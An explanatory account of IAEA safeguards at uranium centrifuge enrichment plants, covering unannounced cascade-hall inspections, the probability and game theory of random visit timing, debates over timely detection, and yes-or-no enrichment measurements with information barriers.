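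Limits on when inspectors can enter can make unannounced visits much more predictable. Whether they can enter in the evening, at weekends or on public and company holidays depends on the country. If they can come only during a 40-hour working week, the operator knows that no one will arrive during the other 128 hours.

### Access

The state has already accepted the inspectors who enter. Under paragraph 89 of the IAEA's model agreement, it may send its own representatives with them, provided that these escorts do not delay or impede them. Escorts can watch what the inspectors look at, answer questions and stop them from wandering, but the hall can't be kept closed because an escort is late.

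Inspectors usually follow a defined route. The IAEA's guide recommends choosing one that keeps proprietary technology out of view but still lets inspectors see the necessary piping. They also have to confirm the size of the hall, so they must be able to walk it from end to end.

Inspectors want to know how the centrifuges are connected and what is flowing between them. Durst and colleagues stress that the IAEA does not need to verify the machines' internal design or operating details, which the operator and its government most want to protect.

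On the route, the criteria allow inspectors to:

- look for unreported equipment for putting uranium into the cascades or taking it out;
- look for changes in how the cascades are connected;
- measure the enrichment of the gas through the wall of the header pipes, the large pipes that serve whole cascades;
- take samples of the gas;
- wipe surfaces with cloths, called swipes, to pick up traces of HEU.

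In practice, operators seldom permit gas samples from the cascade hall. Inspectors take these samples elsewhere and rely on other methods in the hall, including swipes, which the IAEA has used since 1996 to detect enrichment higher than the operator declared. Permission to take swipes also depends on what the state has agreed to.

### One visit, from the gate to the written result

The IAEA chooses a day for the inspection and does not disclose it in advance. Its inspectors arrive at the gate carrying little, because some of their equipment is already in a locked room at the plant. They notify the national authority, which tells the operator that they want to enter the cascade hall. The operator then has two hours to give them access.

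The operator calls escorts and clears the route. The inspectors fetch their equipment, which may include a portable enrichment monitor and its radioactive source. They also need an album of photographs of the hall in its declared state. The album contains sensitive design information, so it stays at the plant in an enclosure that the IAEA and the national authority have both sealed. The inspectors check that the seals are intact before they open the enclosure.

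Inside the hall, the inspectors walk the route with the album and compare the pipes with the photographs. This is slow, and good labelling helps. Durst and colleagues recommend colour-coding the feed, product, tails, water and air lines so that an inspector can follow each one. Inspectors have reason to stop and ask about an extra valve or a new branch in a line.

At some header pipes the inspectors measure whether the gas is LEU, either with the portable monitor or by checking a monitor fixed to the pipe. If the state permits, they wipe some surfaces and bag the swipes for a laboratory. After leaving, they return the album to its enclosure and reseal it. The operator keeps the album but can't open it without breaking the IAEA's seal.

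The inspectors write up what they did and found. They will mostly report finding no undeclared equipment, no change in the piping, and no sign of HEU at the points they measured. The swipe results come later from the laboratory. Under paragraph 90 of the model agreement, the IAEA informs the state of the inspection results at intervals agreed in the Subsidiary Arrangements. If the observations, measurements and records do not match, the IAEA calls this a discrepancy and follows it up, for example by taking more measurements or rechecking the records.

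### What each side gave up

The operators agreed to let inspectors into the cascade halls and, more painfully, gave up control over when they enter. They kept a limit on the number of entries, a say in the route, their escorts and the secrecy of the machines. Operators and national authorities do not normally permit video surveillance in cascade halls, so inspectors do not see what happens there between visits. The IAEA does use cameras elsewhere in enrichment plants, mostly to watch cylinders during the yearly inventory.

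The inspectorates gave up the right to move freely around the plant, visit as often as they liked and take photographs away. In most plants, they also gave up taking gas samples from the hall. They kept the right to choose the day and use their own instruments, because a clean result would have meant nothing otherwise. In their 1981 list of options, Gordon and colleagues had warned that it might not be practicable for the operator's staff to use sealed portable instruments while the inspector stayed outside. Under LFUA, inspectors take the readings themselves, although the operator has considerable control over what is hidden from them.

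### What inspections outside the hall cover

An inspector who went only into the cascade hall could fail to notice that a cylinder was missing. Gordon and colleagues broke each kind of misuse into steps and marked where entry to a process building could help detect it. Entry could help detect HEU production while the enrichment was going on, because the gas itself would be different. Producing excess LEU is the same process as the plant's normal work, so watching the centrifuges run would not reveal the misuse, though an inspector in the hall might notice altered equipment or cylinders that should not be there. If declared uranium was being removed, entry could help only if the inspector happened to see the cylinders involved.

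Inspectors therefore do most of their work in the areas where the operator stores and weighs cylinders. They typically visit once a month, by appointment, and check the whole inventory at least once a year. According to the IAEA's 2019 account, the aim is to have all receipts and shipments available for verification and to verify at least 20% of the flow, chosen at random.

These inspections can also lead to measurements in the cascade halls. If the unexplained difference in the uranium accounts approaches 75 kg of uranium-235, the IAEA may ask to measure the uranium stuck to equipment there. The difference may well have an innocent explanation, since UF6 leaves deposits in pipes and other equipment, but the agency would still want to find the deposits before accepting it.

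LFUA fills one large gap by letting inspectors look for HEU production that cylinder checks might not reveal in time. The 1983 approach dealt much less directly with undeclared LEU made from undeclared feed, for which inspectors later needed other measures.

### How it differs from other ways in

Several other forms of access resemble LFUA, and two of them also use short notice. The Additional Protocol, listed in the table, is a second agreement that a state can conclude with the IAEA, based on a model the agency's Board approved in 1997. It gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

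| Form of access | Warning | Where inspectors may go | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFUA | No date in advance; entry about two hours after notification | The cascade hall, by the agreed route | Ruling out HEU production |
| Announced routine inspection | A schedule or advance notice | Agreed strategic points, mostly outside the hall | Checking declared uranium |
| Short-notice random inspection | Short notice, on a random date | Mainly the areas that handle cylinders | Checking uranium that arrives and leaves |
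| Complementary access | 24 hours, or two hours during certain other visits | Any place on the site, and some places elsewhere | Looking for undeclared material and activities |
| Special inspection | Consultation with the state | Places beyond the routine ones, if the state agrees | Settling what routine inspections cannot |
| Managed access | Depends on the visit | Depends on the visit | Protecting secrets during a visit |

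In a short-notice random inspection regime, the operator records cylinder movements in an electronic "mailbox" before knowing when inspectors will come. The inspectors then compare these entries with the cylinders they find. Some plants have three to six of these inspections a year instead of the scheduled monthly ones. The IAEA notes that this can achieve the same verification with fewer inspection days.

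Complementary access can be confused with LFUA because inspectors already at the site for a routine inspection or design verification can get access within two hours of asking. But it comes from the Additional Protocol, covers the whole site and has no agreed cap on the number of entries. However, the UK government (2018) accepted a protocol whose preamble keeps the frequency and intensity of such activities to the minimum consistent with the aim of strengthening safeguards.

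The IAEA would not use a special inspection, which requires the state's agreement, just to check whether the piping had changed.

An operator who fixes a route or covers a display during an LFUA visit is managing access in the ordinary sense. The Additional Protocol requires the state to say in advance what it wants to manage and why, and its precautions must still allow the IAEA to obtain credible assurance that nothing is undeclared. If an operator conceals too much, the agency will typically clarify the limits with the authorities and return, and the matter could go to its Board of Governors. LFUA adds surprise and a limit on the number of visits to managed access, so an operator who offered only covers and escorts, on a date he chose, would not be offering LFUA.

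### Three hard cases

When inspectors arrive, the operator may tell them that a gas alarm has gone off and nobody can enter the hall until the afternoon. This may be true, since UF6 reacts with moisture in the air to form a toxic, corrosive gas. The model agreement requires inspectors to avoid affecting a plant's safety. According to the preamble to the UK government's protocol, the IAEA must also take account of the need to respect health and safety provisions.

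A real alarm excuses the operator, but inspectors who get in after six hours still see the hall as it looks after six hours' warning. The IAEA should therefore treat the unannounced visit as one that has not yet happened. It should not report a timely entry with a clean result, and it should not count the visit as one of the year's entries, or an operator could use up the allowance with alarms. Meanwhile the inspectors can ask for the alarm records, wait where they can see what leaves the hall, and come back soon. One alarm in several years would mean very little, but three in a year, each on the morning of an inspection, would be reason to raise the matter with the state and perhaps with the Board.

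An inspector on the agreed route may also notice an unfamiliar pipe leading behind a partition. LFUA does not entitle him to follow it. When Gordon and colleagues drew up their list in 1981, they explicitly left access for investigating anomalies to be considered separately, and it remains a separate question. The inspector can ask the escort about the pipe, check the album, and measure or take a swipe from where he is allowed to stand. He can also ask to go and look, and the operator has good reason to agree if the pipe has a legitimate purpose.

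If the operator refuses, the next step depends on whether the state has an Additional Protocol in force. If it does, the IAEA can request complementary access to the place behind the partition, and the two-hour notice should apply because the inspectors are already there on a form of routine inspection. The operator could still manage the access, for instance by covering something unrelated, but he would have to let the inspectors settle the question of the pipe or give them another way to settle it. Without the protocol, the IAEA can ask for clarification and check the pipe against the declared design. After that, its only option is a special inspection, which is slow and contentious, so a question that might take an afternoon to settle under the protocol might take months without it.

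In the last case, the operator never refuses entry, but the plant grows while the number of visits stays fixed. The Portsmouth plant was to have eight process buildings, and the United States had authorised the first two by April 1981. Suppose the parties agree on 12 entries a year for two buildings, and inspectors visit one building each time. Each building gets six visits a year. If the operator adds the other six buildings under the same agreement, each gets an average of one and a half. Most of the plant then goes without a visit for months, even though everyone is still complying with the agreement.

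The unvisited part could matter a great deal. Goldston, Walker and Glaser of Princeton considered a plant with a capacity of 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year. They calculated that, under their assumptions, a reconfigured unit with one-eighth of that capacity could produce 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable material in a month.

The state and the IAEA should therefore renegotiate the terms when a plant expands. The state must tell the agency about changes relevant to safeguards, and the agency re-examines the design information at least once a year, so an expansion should surprise neither side. They could agree on more entries. Inspectors could instead visit every building each time, which would restore coverage but show them more of the plant. Goldston and colleagues favour instruments that keep working when no inspector is present and could prompt the IAEA to follow up quickly.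 Coverage would then depend much less on the number of entries per year, but the operator would have to accept permanent monitoring after agreeing only to occasional visits.

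## How surprise makes up for few visits

A centrifuge plant runs day and night, but under LFUA inspectors usually enter its cascade halls only 4 to 12 times a year. If the operator knew the dates, the visits would be nearly useless against any misuse he could finish and clear away between them. For example, if inspectors came on the first Monday of every month, he could start on Tuesday and return the hall to its declared state before the next visit. A heavier penalty would not deter him, because he would never face it.

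An operator who doesn't know the dates of the 12 yearly visits can't pick a safe month to cheat. He has to allow for an inspection on every day of the year, including the 353 or so when nobody comes.

### The chance of catching a violation

Suppose that inspectors make v visits a year on dates drawn independently at random. A violation is visible in the hall for a fraction T of the year, and inspectors who visit during that time notice it with probability d. A single visit then catches the violation with probability dT and misses it with probability 1 − dT. All v visits miss it with probability (1 − dT)^v, so

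chance of detection = 1 − (1 − dT)^v.

For a violation visible for one month, T is 1/12. If inspectors never overlook anything (d = 1), the probability that four visits detect it is 1 − (11/12)^4, or 29%.

| Violation visible for | Chance of noticing it on a visit (d) | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | 1 | 2% | 6% |
| One month | 1 | 29% | 65% |
| One month | 0.5 | 16% | 40% |
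| Three months | 1 | 68% | 97% |
| Three months | 0.5 | 41% | 80% |

A few random visits are likely to catch slow misuse but not fast misuse. Each extra visit adds less to the chance of detection than the one before. To have a 90% chance of detecting a one-month violation, inspectors would need 27 visits a year if they never missed it during a visit, and 55 if they missed it half the time.

The formula holds only if inspectors may come at any hour of the year, the operator gets no hint of the dates, and he can't hide the violation in the two hours or so between notification and entry. It also assumes that each visit has an independent chance of detecting the violation, which is doubtful when d is below 1. If inspectors overlook half of all violations because the agreed route passes only half of the places where one could be visible, a second visit along the same route would miss the same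 violations as the first. Then 12 visits would catch a one-month violation with probability 32% (half of 65%) instead of 40%. Inspectors could avoid this by varying the route, if the agreement lets them.

*Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on the mathematics of inspection, gives a simple test of deterrence: the operator must expect to gain less from breaking the rules than from keeping them. If he gains nothing by keeping them, the visits deter him when

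chance of detection × his loss if inspectors catch him > chance of escape × his gain if they don't.

At a 29% chance of detection, the loss has to be at least 2.4 times the gain. At 65%, a loss a little over half the gain is enough. Nobody can measure how much a government would value a secret stock of HEU, or how much it would fear exposure, so the IAEA can't use this calculation to decide how many visits are enough. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, recall a dispute over whether the agency could use one detection probability for states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett said the officials who wanted to do so were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem."

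Inspectors can also lose the advantage of surprise without announcing their visits. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, studied American nursing homes, where inspections are unannounced but often follow a predictable schedule. The homes made less effort just after an inspection, when another was unlikely, and more as the next came due. Patients' survival followed the same pattern. An inspectorate that visited a cascade hall on one random day each calendar month would create a similar problem, because after a visit on the 2nd the operator would know that no inspector would return that month.

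Random inspections aren't always better than regular ones. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) modelled an employer who inspects a worker on a long project. They found regular inspections best if the worker's effort mainly speeds up a breakthrough, and random ones best if it mainly delays a breakdown. Safeguards look more like the second case, since inspectors want to prevent a bad event, though a state differs greatly from an employee, who can be dismissed.

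### When the year's visits run out

The operator sees every entry to his hall, so he can keep track of the visits. Once inspectors have made the last agreed visit of the year, he knows that no more will come under LFUA until January. The formula above does not account for this because it assumes that he starts a violation without regard to the visits already made.

He would often get a whole month this way. Four random visits all fall in the first eleven months of the year with probability (11/12)^4, or 71%. For 12 visits the probability is 35%, so a patient operator would wait about three years on average for a December with no visits left. During that month the cap would rule out a surprise visit, though he would still face the regular inspections outside the hall, and in January inspectors might find traces of HEU on their swipes.

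Mathematicians have studied this problem since the early 1960s. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party follows legal rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them as surely and as early as possible. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised a classic version in 1962 for arms control agreements. In his model, the inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods, and the other side counts them and decides when to violate the agreement.

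von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended Dresher's game and solved it in general. In the smallest case there are two periods, say the two halves of a year, and one inspection. The inspector scores +1 if he catches a violation, −1 if one succeeds and 0 if there is none, and the operator scores the opposite. A visit in the same half-year as the violation always catches it. The table gives the inspector's score.

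| | Operator complies in the first half | Operator violates in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in the first half | −1 (no visit remains, so the operator violates in the second half) | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 (the visit is still to come, so the operator complies) | −1 |

An inspector who always visited in the same half would invite a violation in the other, so he has to choose between them at random. Let p be the probability that he visits in the first half.

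- If the operator violates in the first half, the inspector's average score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.
- If the operator complies in the first half, it is −p.

The operator will choose whichever option gives the inspector the lower score, so the inspector does best by making the two scores equal. Setting 2p − 1 = −p gives p = 1/3 and an average score of −1/3. By the same reasoning, the operator should violate in the first half with probability 1/3. If both play this way, the inspector catches a violation in one case out of nine and misses one in four, and the operator complies all year in the other four. Half of the missed violations happen in the second half of the year, after the inspector has used his visit.

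The stakes in this example are equal, which is unrealistic for nuclear weapons. If the operator loses ten times as much when the inspector catches him as he gains from success, p falls to 1/12 and the inspector's average score improves from −1/3 to −1/12. The inspector now nearly always saves his visit for the second half, because a small chance of a visit is enough to restrain the operator in the first.

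Von Stengel also considered an inspector who publicly commits to these odds, for instance with a randomizing device that others can check. The operator then knows the odds but not the date. In this version, where a caught violation also counts as a failure for the inspector, the operator complies as long as any visit remains and violates once none is left. The model describes an operator who wants to violate if he can do so safely. Inspectors have to assume they face such an operator, though most operators presumably don't want to violate.

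### Keeping the next visit possible

The most thorough fix would be to agree on an average number of visits instead of a maximum. Each day, a random draw would give a 12 in 365 chance of an inspection. The operator would learn nothing by counting visits, because tomorrow's chance would be the same whether inspectors had come twice that year or twenty times. A one-month violation would face a 64% chance of detection whenever it began, almost the same as with a fixed total of 12 visits. Von Stengel suggests an agreed overall frequency as a possible treaty rule, though he leaves its analysis to others. Operators would object, with some reason, that there was no longer a limit on visits. They would have between 9 and 15 visits in about two years out of three, but 18 or more in an occasional year.

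The parties could make the weakness rarer, but not remove it, by keeping a ceiling and counting it over a longer period. If inspectors spread 36 visits at random over three years, the operator would have a 36% chance of a final month without visits once every three years, instead of a 35% chance every year.

Inspectors could also hold one visit back until the last weeks of the year, so that the operator could never treat the autumn as safe. At a plant with 12 visits, the other 11 would still have a 62% chance of catching a one-month violation, so holding one back would weaken detection only slightly. At a plant with four visits, the loss would be larger, with the chance falling from 29% to 23% for most of the year. Inspectors would have to use the reserved visit fairly often, or operators would learn to ignore it.

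Avenhaus and Krieger note that if an agreement fixes the number of visits for a whole state, the operator of a single plant doesn't know how many to expect. This uncertainty helps against an operator acting alone, but safeguards are mainly a check on states, and a government can add up the visits to all its plants. If plants in several countries shared one allowance, the total would be harder to track unless their governments exchanged their counts.

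### How quickly a large plant could work

The larger the plant, the less time a violation needs. Boyer gives a rule of thumb of about 5,000 SWU to make one significant quantity of HEU from natural uranium. A plant with a capacity of 1 million SWU a year, the same size as the 1,000-tonne plant in the earlier examples, does that much work in

5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × 365 = 1.8 days.

That would take the whole output of the plant. One fiftieth of it, or 20,000 SWU a year, would need three months.

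Random visits work much better in the slow case. Twelve visits have only a 6% chance of coinciding with a two-day violation, but a 97% chance of catching one that lasts three months, if inspectors look in the right part of the plant. If the plant had eight halls and inspectors saw one at random on each visit, d would be 1/8 and the chance of catching the three-month violation would fall to 32%.

The 1.8 days is an ideal figure. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, a 2016 analysis from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, Goldston, Walker and Glaser worked through more realistic cases and found production rates about half the ideal. The operator would also need time to convert the plant. They still thought a large plant might produce its first significant quantity within days of starting conversion, and noted that a stock of LEU on site would shorten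 the work. They presented their scenarios as only a qualitative guide.

Signs of a violation can be visible for longer than production lasts. The operator has to change the pipes before production starts, and particles of HEU may stay on surfaces after the operator has put everything back. If such traces lasted three months and inspectors wiped the right places, 12 visits would again have a 97% chance of finding them. Surprise visits can therefore make it likely that inspectors eventually learn of even a quick violation, but not that they learn of it within days.

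The visits also don't reliably meet the IAEA's one-month target for detecting HEU production. Even with perfect inspectors, 12 random visits a year would meet it only about two times in three.

*Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) develops one of the inspection games that measure the delay in detection directly. Avenhaus and Krieger solved a case in which inspectors can come only at the end of each of the first three quarters, and a thorough check at the end of the year finds any violation they missed. The operator tries to delay detection as long as he can. With one surprise visit the average delay is 5.5 months, and with two it is 4 months. If the operator knew the dates, he could always find a gap of six months, with either one visit or two.

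Surprise shortens the detection delay only slightly with one visit and by a third with two. The gain is modest because a violation in this game stays visible until somebody finds it. Surprise helps far more against an operator who can remove the evidence before a scheduled visit.

### Whether a month is soon enough

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, criticized the one-month target in a draft conference paper, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). He concluded that safeguards could not detect the diversion of weapons material in time.

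Cochran first argued that the target is longer than the time a state would need. By the IAEA's own estimates, a state could turn HEU metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, and a compound such as UF6 in one to three weeks. As a historical check on the shorter estimate, he reckoned that in July 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium components for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also observed that resistance from member states and a lack of resources kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied.

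His second argument was that a target of a week or two would still leave no time for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for IAEA staff to report to the agency's Board of Governors and the Board to report to the UN Security Council. He concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not have enrichment plants at all, which would have meant closing the Dutch, German and Japanese ones.

Part of the reply is in Cochran's own paper. The advisory group that proposed the figures in 1977 called them provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such. The conversion times also assume, pessimistically, that the state has already built its secret workshops, tested the processes and assembled every non-nuclear part of the weapon. A state that had not done all this would need longer. The IAEA accepts longer detection times where it has concluded that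 a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, although this is safe only if that conclusion is correct.

Cochran also quotes Marvin Miller, who had reviewed the risks of centrifuge plants. Miller wrote that confidence in the IAEA's ability to detect HEU production had improved dramatically since inspectors began taking swipe samples.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks inspectors would never find out, but a weaker one to Cochran, who thinks they would find out too late. The IAEA's model agreement gives safeguards two aims, timely detection and deterrence "by the risk of early detection", and surprise does more for deterrence. A government that fears exposure has to reckon with a visit on any day, while one that has decided to build a bomb whatever others think could refuse to let inspectors in. That refusal would warn other governments, but the frequency of visits doesn't affect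 whether they could do anything useful in the following weeks.

### Watching between visits

Catching short violations by adding visits would be impractical. Inspectors would have to make about 420 random visits a year, more than one a day, to have a 90% chance of catching a two-day violation. Smith, Jordan and colleagues (2015) note in the *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management* that the IAEA lacks the staff and money to keep inspectors at a plant continuously to measure all the uranium passing through. This is one reason the agency has been exploring unattended instruments.

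Goldston and colleagues propose that the IAEA call for entry under LFUA if several independent signals from such instruments suggested a problem, with inspectors stationed near enough to arrive promptly. If the operator refused, or the inspectors found serious misuse, the agency would first try to settle the matter with the state. As a last step, its Director General could convene the Board within hours. Goldston and colleagues think this prospect would be a powerful deterrent. The plan also partly answers Cochran's complaint about slow reporting, though the Board may still take weeks to agree on a response.

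They insist that entries prompted by instruments must be extremely rare, because false alarms would disrupt the plant and damage the IAEA's credibility. But even rare alarms would make running out of visits more serious. If inspectors made their last permitted visit in October and an instrument raised an alarm in November, they would have no right left to enter under LFUA. The parties would have to reserve some visits for alarms or exclude alarm visits from the cap. In return, the operator would want assurance that inspectors couldn't produce an alarm whenever they wanted another look at the hall.

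## Measurements that reveal only a yes or a no

On one of the year's few visits, an inspector wants to check whether the gas in a cascade hall header pipe is LEU. The operator is willing to reveal that, but would rather reveal nothing else. According to *Gamma techniques*, the HSP concluded that inspectors should use a go/no-go technique in the cascade areas. This technique shows only whether a value is on the permitted side of a limit. Here the limit is 20% uranium-235, so gas at 4% and gas at 19% produce the same result.

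### What a number would give away

The exact enrichment of the product is not much of a secret on its own, since power companies specify it in their orders and inspectors already have samples from the cylinders analysed. It becomes sensitive when combined with other figures. Someone who knows the enrichment of the feed, product and tails, and the flow rate of one of them, can calculate the plant's separative work, and from that the output per machine, which competitors would like to know.

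The HSP's choice follows a general principle that a check should disclose only what the question requires. The IAEA's model agreement already limited the agency to the minimum information it needed. If the question is whether the gas is below 20%, a yes or a no answers it completely, and an exact figure would tell the inspector more than necessary.

The limit has to be fixed in advance for this to work. If an inspector could choose a new limit for each reading, he could ask whether the enrichment was below 50%, then below 25%, and so on. Seven answers would place it within a range of less than one percentage point.

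The instrument itself has to measure much more than it displays. Arms-control specialists call the part that withholds the rest an information barrier.

### From gamma rays to enrichment

Inspectors can measure the gas without opening the pipe, in four steps.

1. They count the uranium-235. It emits gamma rays with a characteristic energy of 185.7 kiloelectronvolts, some of which pass through the pipe wall to a detector outside. The more uranium-235 the detector faces, the higher the count.
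2. They estimate how much uranium is present altogether, because the count alone is ambiguous. Gas at 4% gives the same count as gas at 20% that is one-fifth as dense. Inspectors can shine radiation through the pipe and see how much the gas absorbs. They can also use a radioactive source to make the uranium emit X-rays of its own, whose strength depends on the total amount.
3. They divide the first result by the second. If γ is the uranium-235 signal, p the gas pressure and K a constant found by calibration, the enrichment is E = K × γ / p.
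4. They correct for uranium deposited on the inside of the pipe, which emits the same gamma rays as the gas.

The deposits caused most of the trouble. Suppose the gas produces g counts a second and the deposit r times as many. After t seconds the detector has registered (1 + r)gt counts, with a random error of about the square root of that number. Even if the inspector knows the deposit's share exactly and subtracts it, the relative error in the gas signal is

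√((1 + r) / (g × t)).

The counting time needed for a given precision is therefore proportional to 1 + r. With a deposit 20 times as active as the gas, inspectors have to count 21 times as long as with a clean pipe.

They usually don't know the deposit's share. One remedy is to measure twice with different collimators, metal shields that restrict what the detector can see. Gas fills the pipe while the deposit lies on the wall, so the two collimators pick them up in different proportions:

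- first reading = a₁ × gas + b₁ × deposit
- second reading = a₂ × gas + b₂ × deposit

Solving for the gas gives

gas = (b₂ × first reading − b₁ × second reading) / (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

If the proportions are nearly the same, the denominator of this fraction is close to zero, and a small counting error becomes a large error in the gas signal. The constants also assume that the deposit is spread evenly.

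### Five minutes, half an hour, or longer

Gamma measurements worked well where the gas was dense. *Development of an Enrichment Monitor for the Portsmouth GCEP* (Strittmatter, Stovall and Sprinkle, 1983) described a prototype that Los Alamos had tried on a feed line at the Oak Ridge gaseous diffusion plant. For 14 cylinders of uranium at about 0.9% enrichment, its readings differed from laboratory results by 0.2% on average, with a spread of 1.3%. The spread was larger than the 0.5% expected from counting statistics, probably because the detector had moved slightly.

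The original detector had reached the researchers' goal of 1% accuracy in the laboratory, but it unexpectedly fell short at the plant because decay products of uranium-238 created too much background radiation. The researchers replaced it with a germanium detector, which distinguishes energies better but needs cooling with liquid nitrogen.

In Urenco's centrifuge pipes the gas is more than a hundred times thinner, so the deposits matter much more. Published estimates of the time needed there varied. In *Results from the Study of UF6 Consumption on Centrifuge Process Piping* (1984), Strittmatter, Pratt and colleagues reported that a five-minute measurement could confirm the absence of HEU under the operating conditions they had seen in the United States. In *Measurement of the Enrichment of Uranium in the Pipework* (1985), Close, Strittmatter and colleagues drew on American and British work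 and expected a measurement to take about 30 minutes, including setup, for pipes about 11 cm across. They called the results from commercial plants very encouraging, but warned that some features of the instrument would have to suit each plant.

The Americans also wrote a procedure for inspectors, described in *Application of the limited frequency-unannounced access strategy measurement technology* (1985). It first checks whether the gas now in the pipe is enriched above 20%, then whether any such gas has been there in the last 24 hours. The second check matters because the operator has about two hours between notification and entry. Software in a portable analyser led the inspector through the steps and made the decision automatically, and the IAEA held a first session to evaluate it.

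West German researchers wanted the same two answers. Richter, Stein and Lauppe (1985), in *Gamma-Ray Spectrometry in the Cascade Area of a Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant*, reported measurements at Almelo with equipment the IAEA already had. *Non-destructive verification techniques for centrifuge enrichment plants* (1986) reported discouraging results from Almelo and Gronau, Urenco's German plant. Simple gamma counting could not determine the enrichment when the pressure was unknown. Adding a pressure measurement would help, but only on "very optimistic assumptions" about how the plants were operating. The two-collimator test needed long counts and evenly spread deposits because the collimators differed too little.

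Better collimators improved these measurements. Wichers, Aaldijk and colleagues (1993), in *Computer-optimized gamma-NDA geometries for uranium enrichment verification of gaseous UF6*, designed a pair for small pipes and gave an average measurement time of about half an hour, even with deposits 20 times as active as the gas.

A half-hour measurement is tolerable for one pipe, but repeating it across a whole plant would take too long. In *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* (Baker, Dekker and colleagues, 1994), Urenco's own staff complained of long measurements, complicated techniques and the time that inspectors and their escorts spent on them. Inspectors had nevertheless used a portable instrument, the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor, at Capenhurst in England to confirm that the pipes held LEU.

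IAEA inspectors later used a monitor of the same name for a different purpose. From December 1997 to October 1998, it helped them gain confidence that the United States was blending surplus HEU down to LEU at the Portsmouth gaseous diffusion plant. *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1999) describes how it measured the enrichment in one HEU pipe and one LEU pipe. Equipment of this kind can therefore produce a number, so showing only a yes or a no is a choice.

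### Why a rough instrument can be good enough

The HSP's question was easier than it looks, because commercial product at 3 to 5% is far below the 20% limit. Suppose an instrument has a random error (standard deviation) of one percentage point and, as a safety margin, confirms LEU only if its reading is more than three standard deviations below the limit, which means below 17%. Gas at 4% would fail only if the reading were 13 standard deviations too high, which in practice will never happen through random error. Gas at exactly 20% would pass about once in 740 measurements.

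These odds cover random error only. A wrong calibration or an uneven deposit could push every reading in the same direction, and repeating the measurement would not reveal the error.

The margin is much smaller if a plant makes fuel close to the limit, as some developers of advanced reactors would like. Product at 19.75% is only 0.25 percentage points below the limit. To confirm with the same caution that it is below, the random error would have to be less than about 0.08 points, or 0.4% of the value. The Oak Ridge prototype had a spread three times as large, and it worked with dense gas. An instrument that was precise enough would measure the enrichment almost exactly, so the operator would depend entirely on the information barrier to keep the figure from the inspector.

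### Instruments that stay behind

Because portable measurements were slow, Urenco turned to a permanently installed instrument. Britain's safeguards support programme developed the Continuous Enrichment Monitor for the IAEA, and an early version was installed on pipes at Capenhurst in 1989. In July 1992 a version with eight detectors began monitoring eight cascades there. Baker and colleagues reported that it confirmed LEU throughout and reliably detected interruptions in the gas.

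Engineers also had to adjust one detector's calibration. They had fitted the detector before any UF6 entered the cascade, and a deposit built up during commissioning. When the gas later stopped flowing for a while, they found that the deposit's signal was more than twice as strong as the gas's.

In a much shorter trial at Almelo, the monitor spent one day on a tails pipe with a nominal enrichment of 0.3% and two days on a product pipe at 4%. The readings varied about as much as counting statistics predicted, but three days is too short to learn much about reliability over years.

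Urenco welcomed the monitor, although it discloses more than a portable go/no-go check does. The monitor calculates and logs the amount of uranium-235 in the pipe, the pressure and the enrichment, and an inspector can see from its record when each cascade stopped and for how long. But its detectors sit outside the area covered by LFUA, and the operator has to provide little more than a short length of pipe, space for a cabinet and a reliable power supply. This is a reasonable trade for a company whose worry is visitors looking at centrifuges.

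The newer On-Line Enrichment Monitor is installed on the pipes that serve a whole unit, which is a group of cascades. Goldston and colleagues described it in 2016 as approved for use and just beginning to enter service. It measures the uranium-235 in the gas to within a few percent, and uses pressure and temperature to calculate the enrichment. A large plant with eight units would need 24 monitors, one each for the feed, product and tails of every unit.

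With that many monitors, false alarms become a serious problem. If each monitor gave one reading an hour, they would produce about 210,000 readings a year, and an alarm set three standard deviations above the normal enrichment would go off by chance about 280 times. Setting the alarm at 20% enrichment would avoid nearly all of these in a plant making ordinary fuel. Baker and colleagues also worried about false alarms, because each one would take a lot of work to resolve and cast undeserved doubt on the plant.

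Load cells, which are electronic scales, can weigh the cylinders at the feed and withdrawal stations as they empty or fill. Together with the enrichment monitors, they could show almost at once whether the uranium and uranium-235 entering each unit match what leaves it. This would help detect undeclared LEU, which the go/no-go check can't do. But the same readings give the enrichment and flow of all three streams, which is enough to calculate separative work. A state already declares its plant's capacity, but these readings would also reveal how well each unit performs from day to day.

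| Method | What inspectors learn | What the operator exposes | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable go/no-go check | Whether the gas in one pipe is LEU | The hall itself during the visit, but little about performance | About 5 to 30 minutes a pipe in good conditions |
| Swipe samples | Whether particles of HEU are present, including old ones | Part of the plant's history | Results come later; dates are uncertain |
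| Continuous monitor on each cascade | Whether the product stays LEU | Pressure, enrichment and stoppages | Deposits can upset the calibration |
| On-line monitor on each unit | Enrichment of feed, product and tails | Performance of the unit, if combined with flow | Accurate to a few percent |
| Load cells | Weight of uranium entering and leaving | Production rate | The operator shares control of them |
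| Cameras and seals | Whether anyone moved a cylinder or opened equipment | Working routines | No view inside the pipes |

Cameras and seals don't measure uranium, but they protect the measurements of it. Besides seals on cylinders, the IAEA suggests sensors on panels that cover hidden pipes, so that it receives an alarm if someone opens a panel. Cameras take more work because an inspector has to review the pictures, and motion can trigger thousands of them a month in areas where staff are present day and night.

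### When the answer is yes and something is still wrong

Suppose an inspector measures two product pipes and gets a yes from both, while another cascade elsewhere in the hall is making HEU. Both readings are correct, but they don't establish what the rest of the plant is producing.

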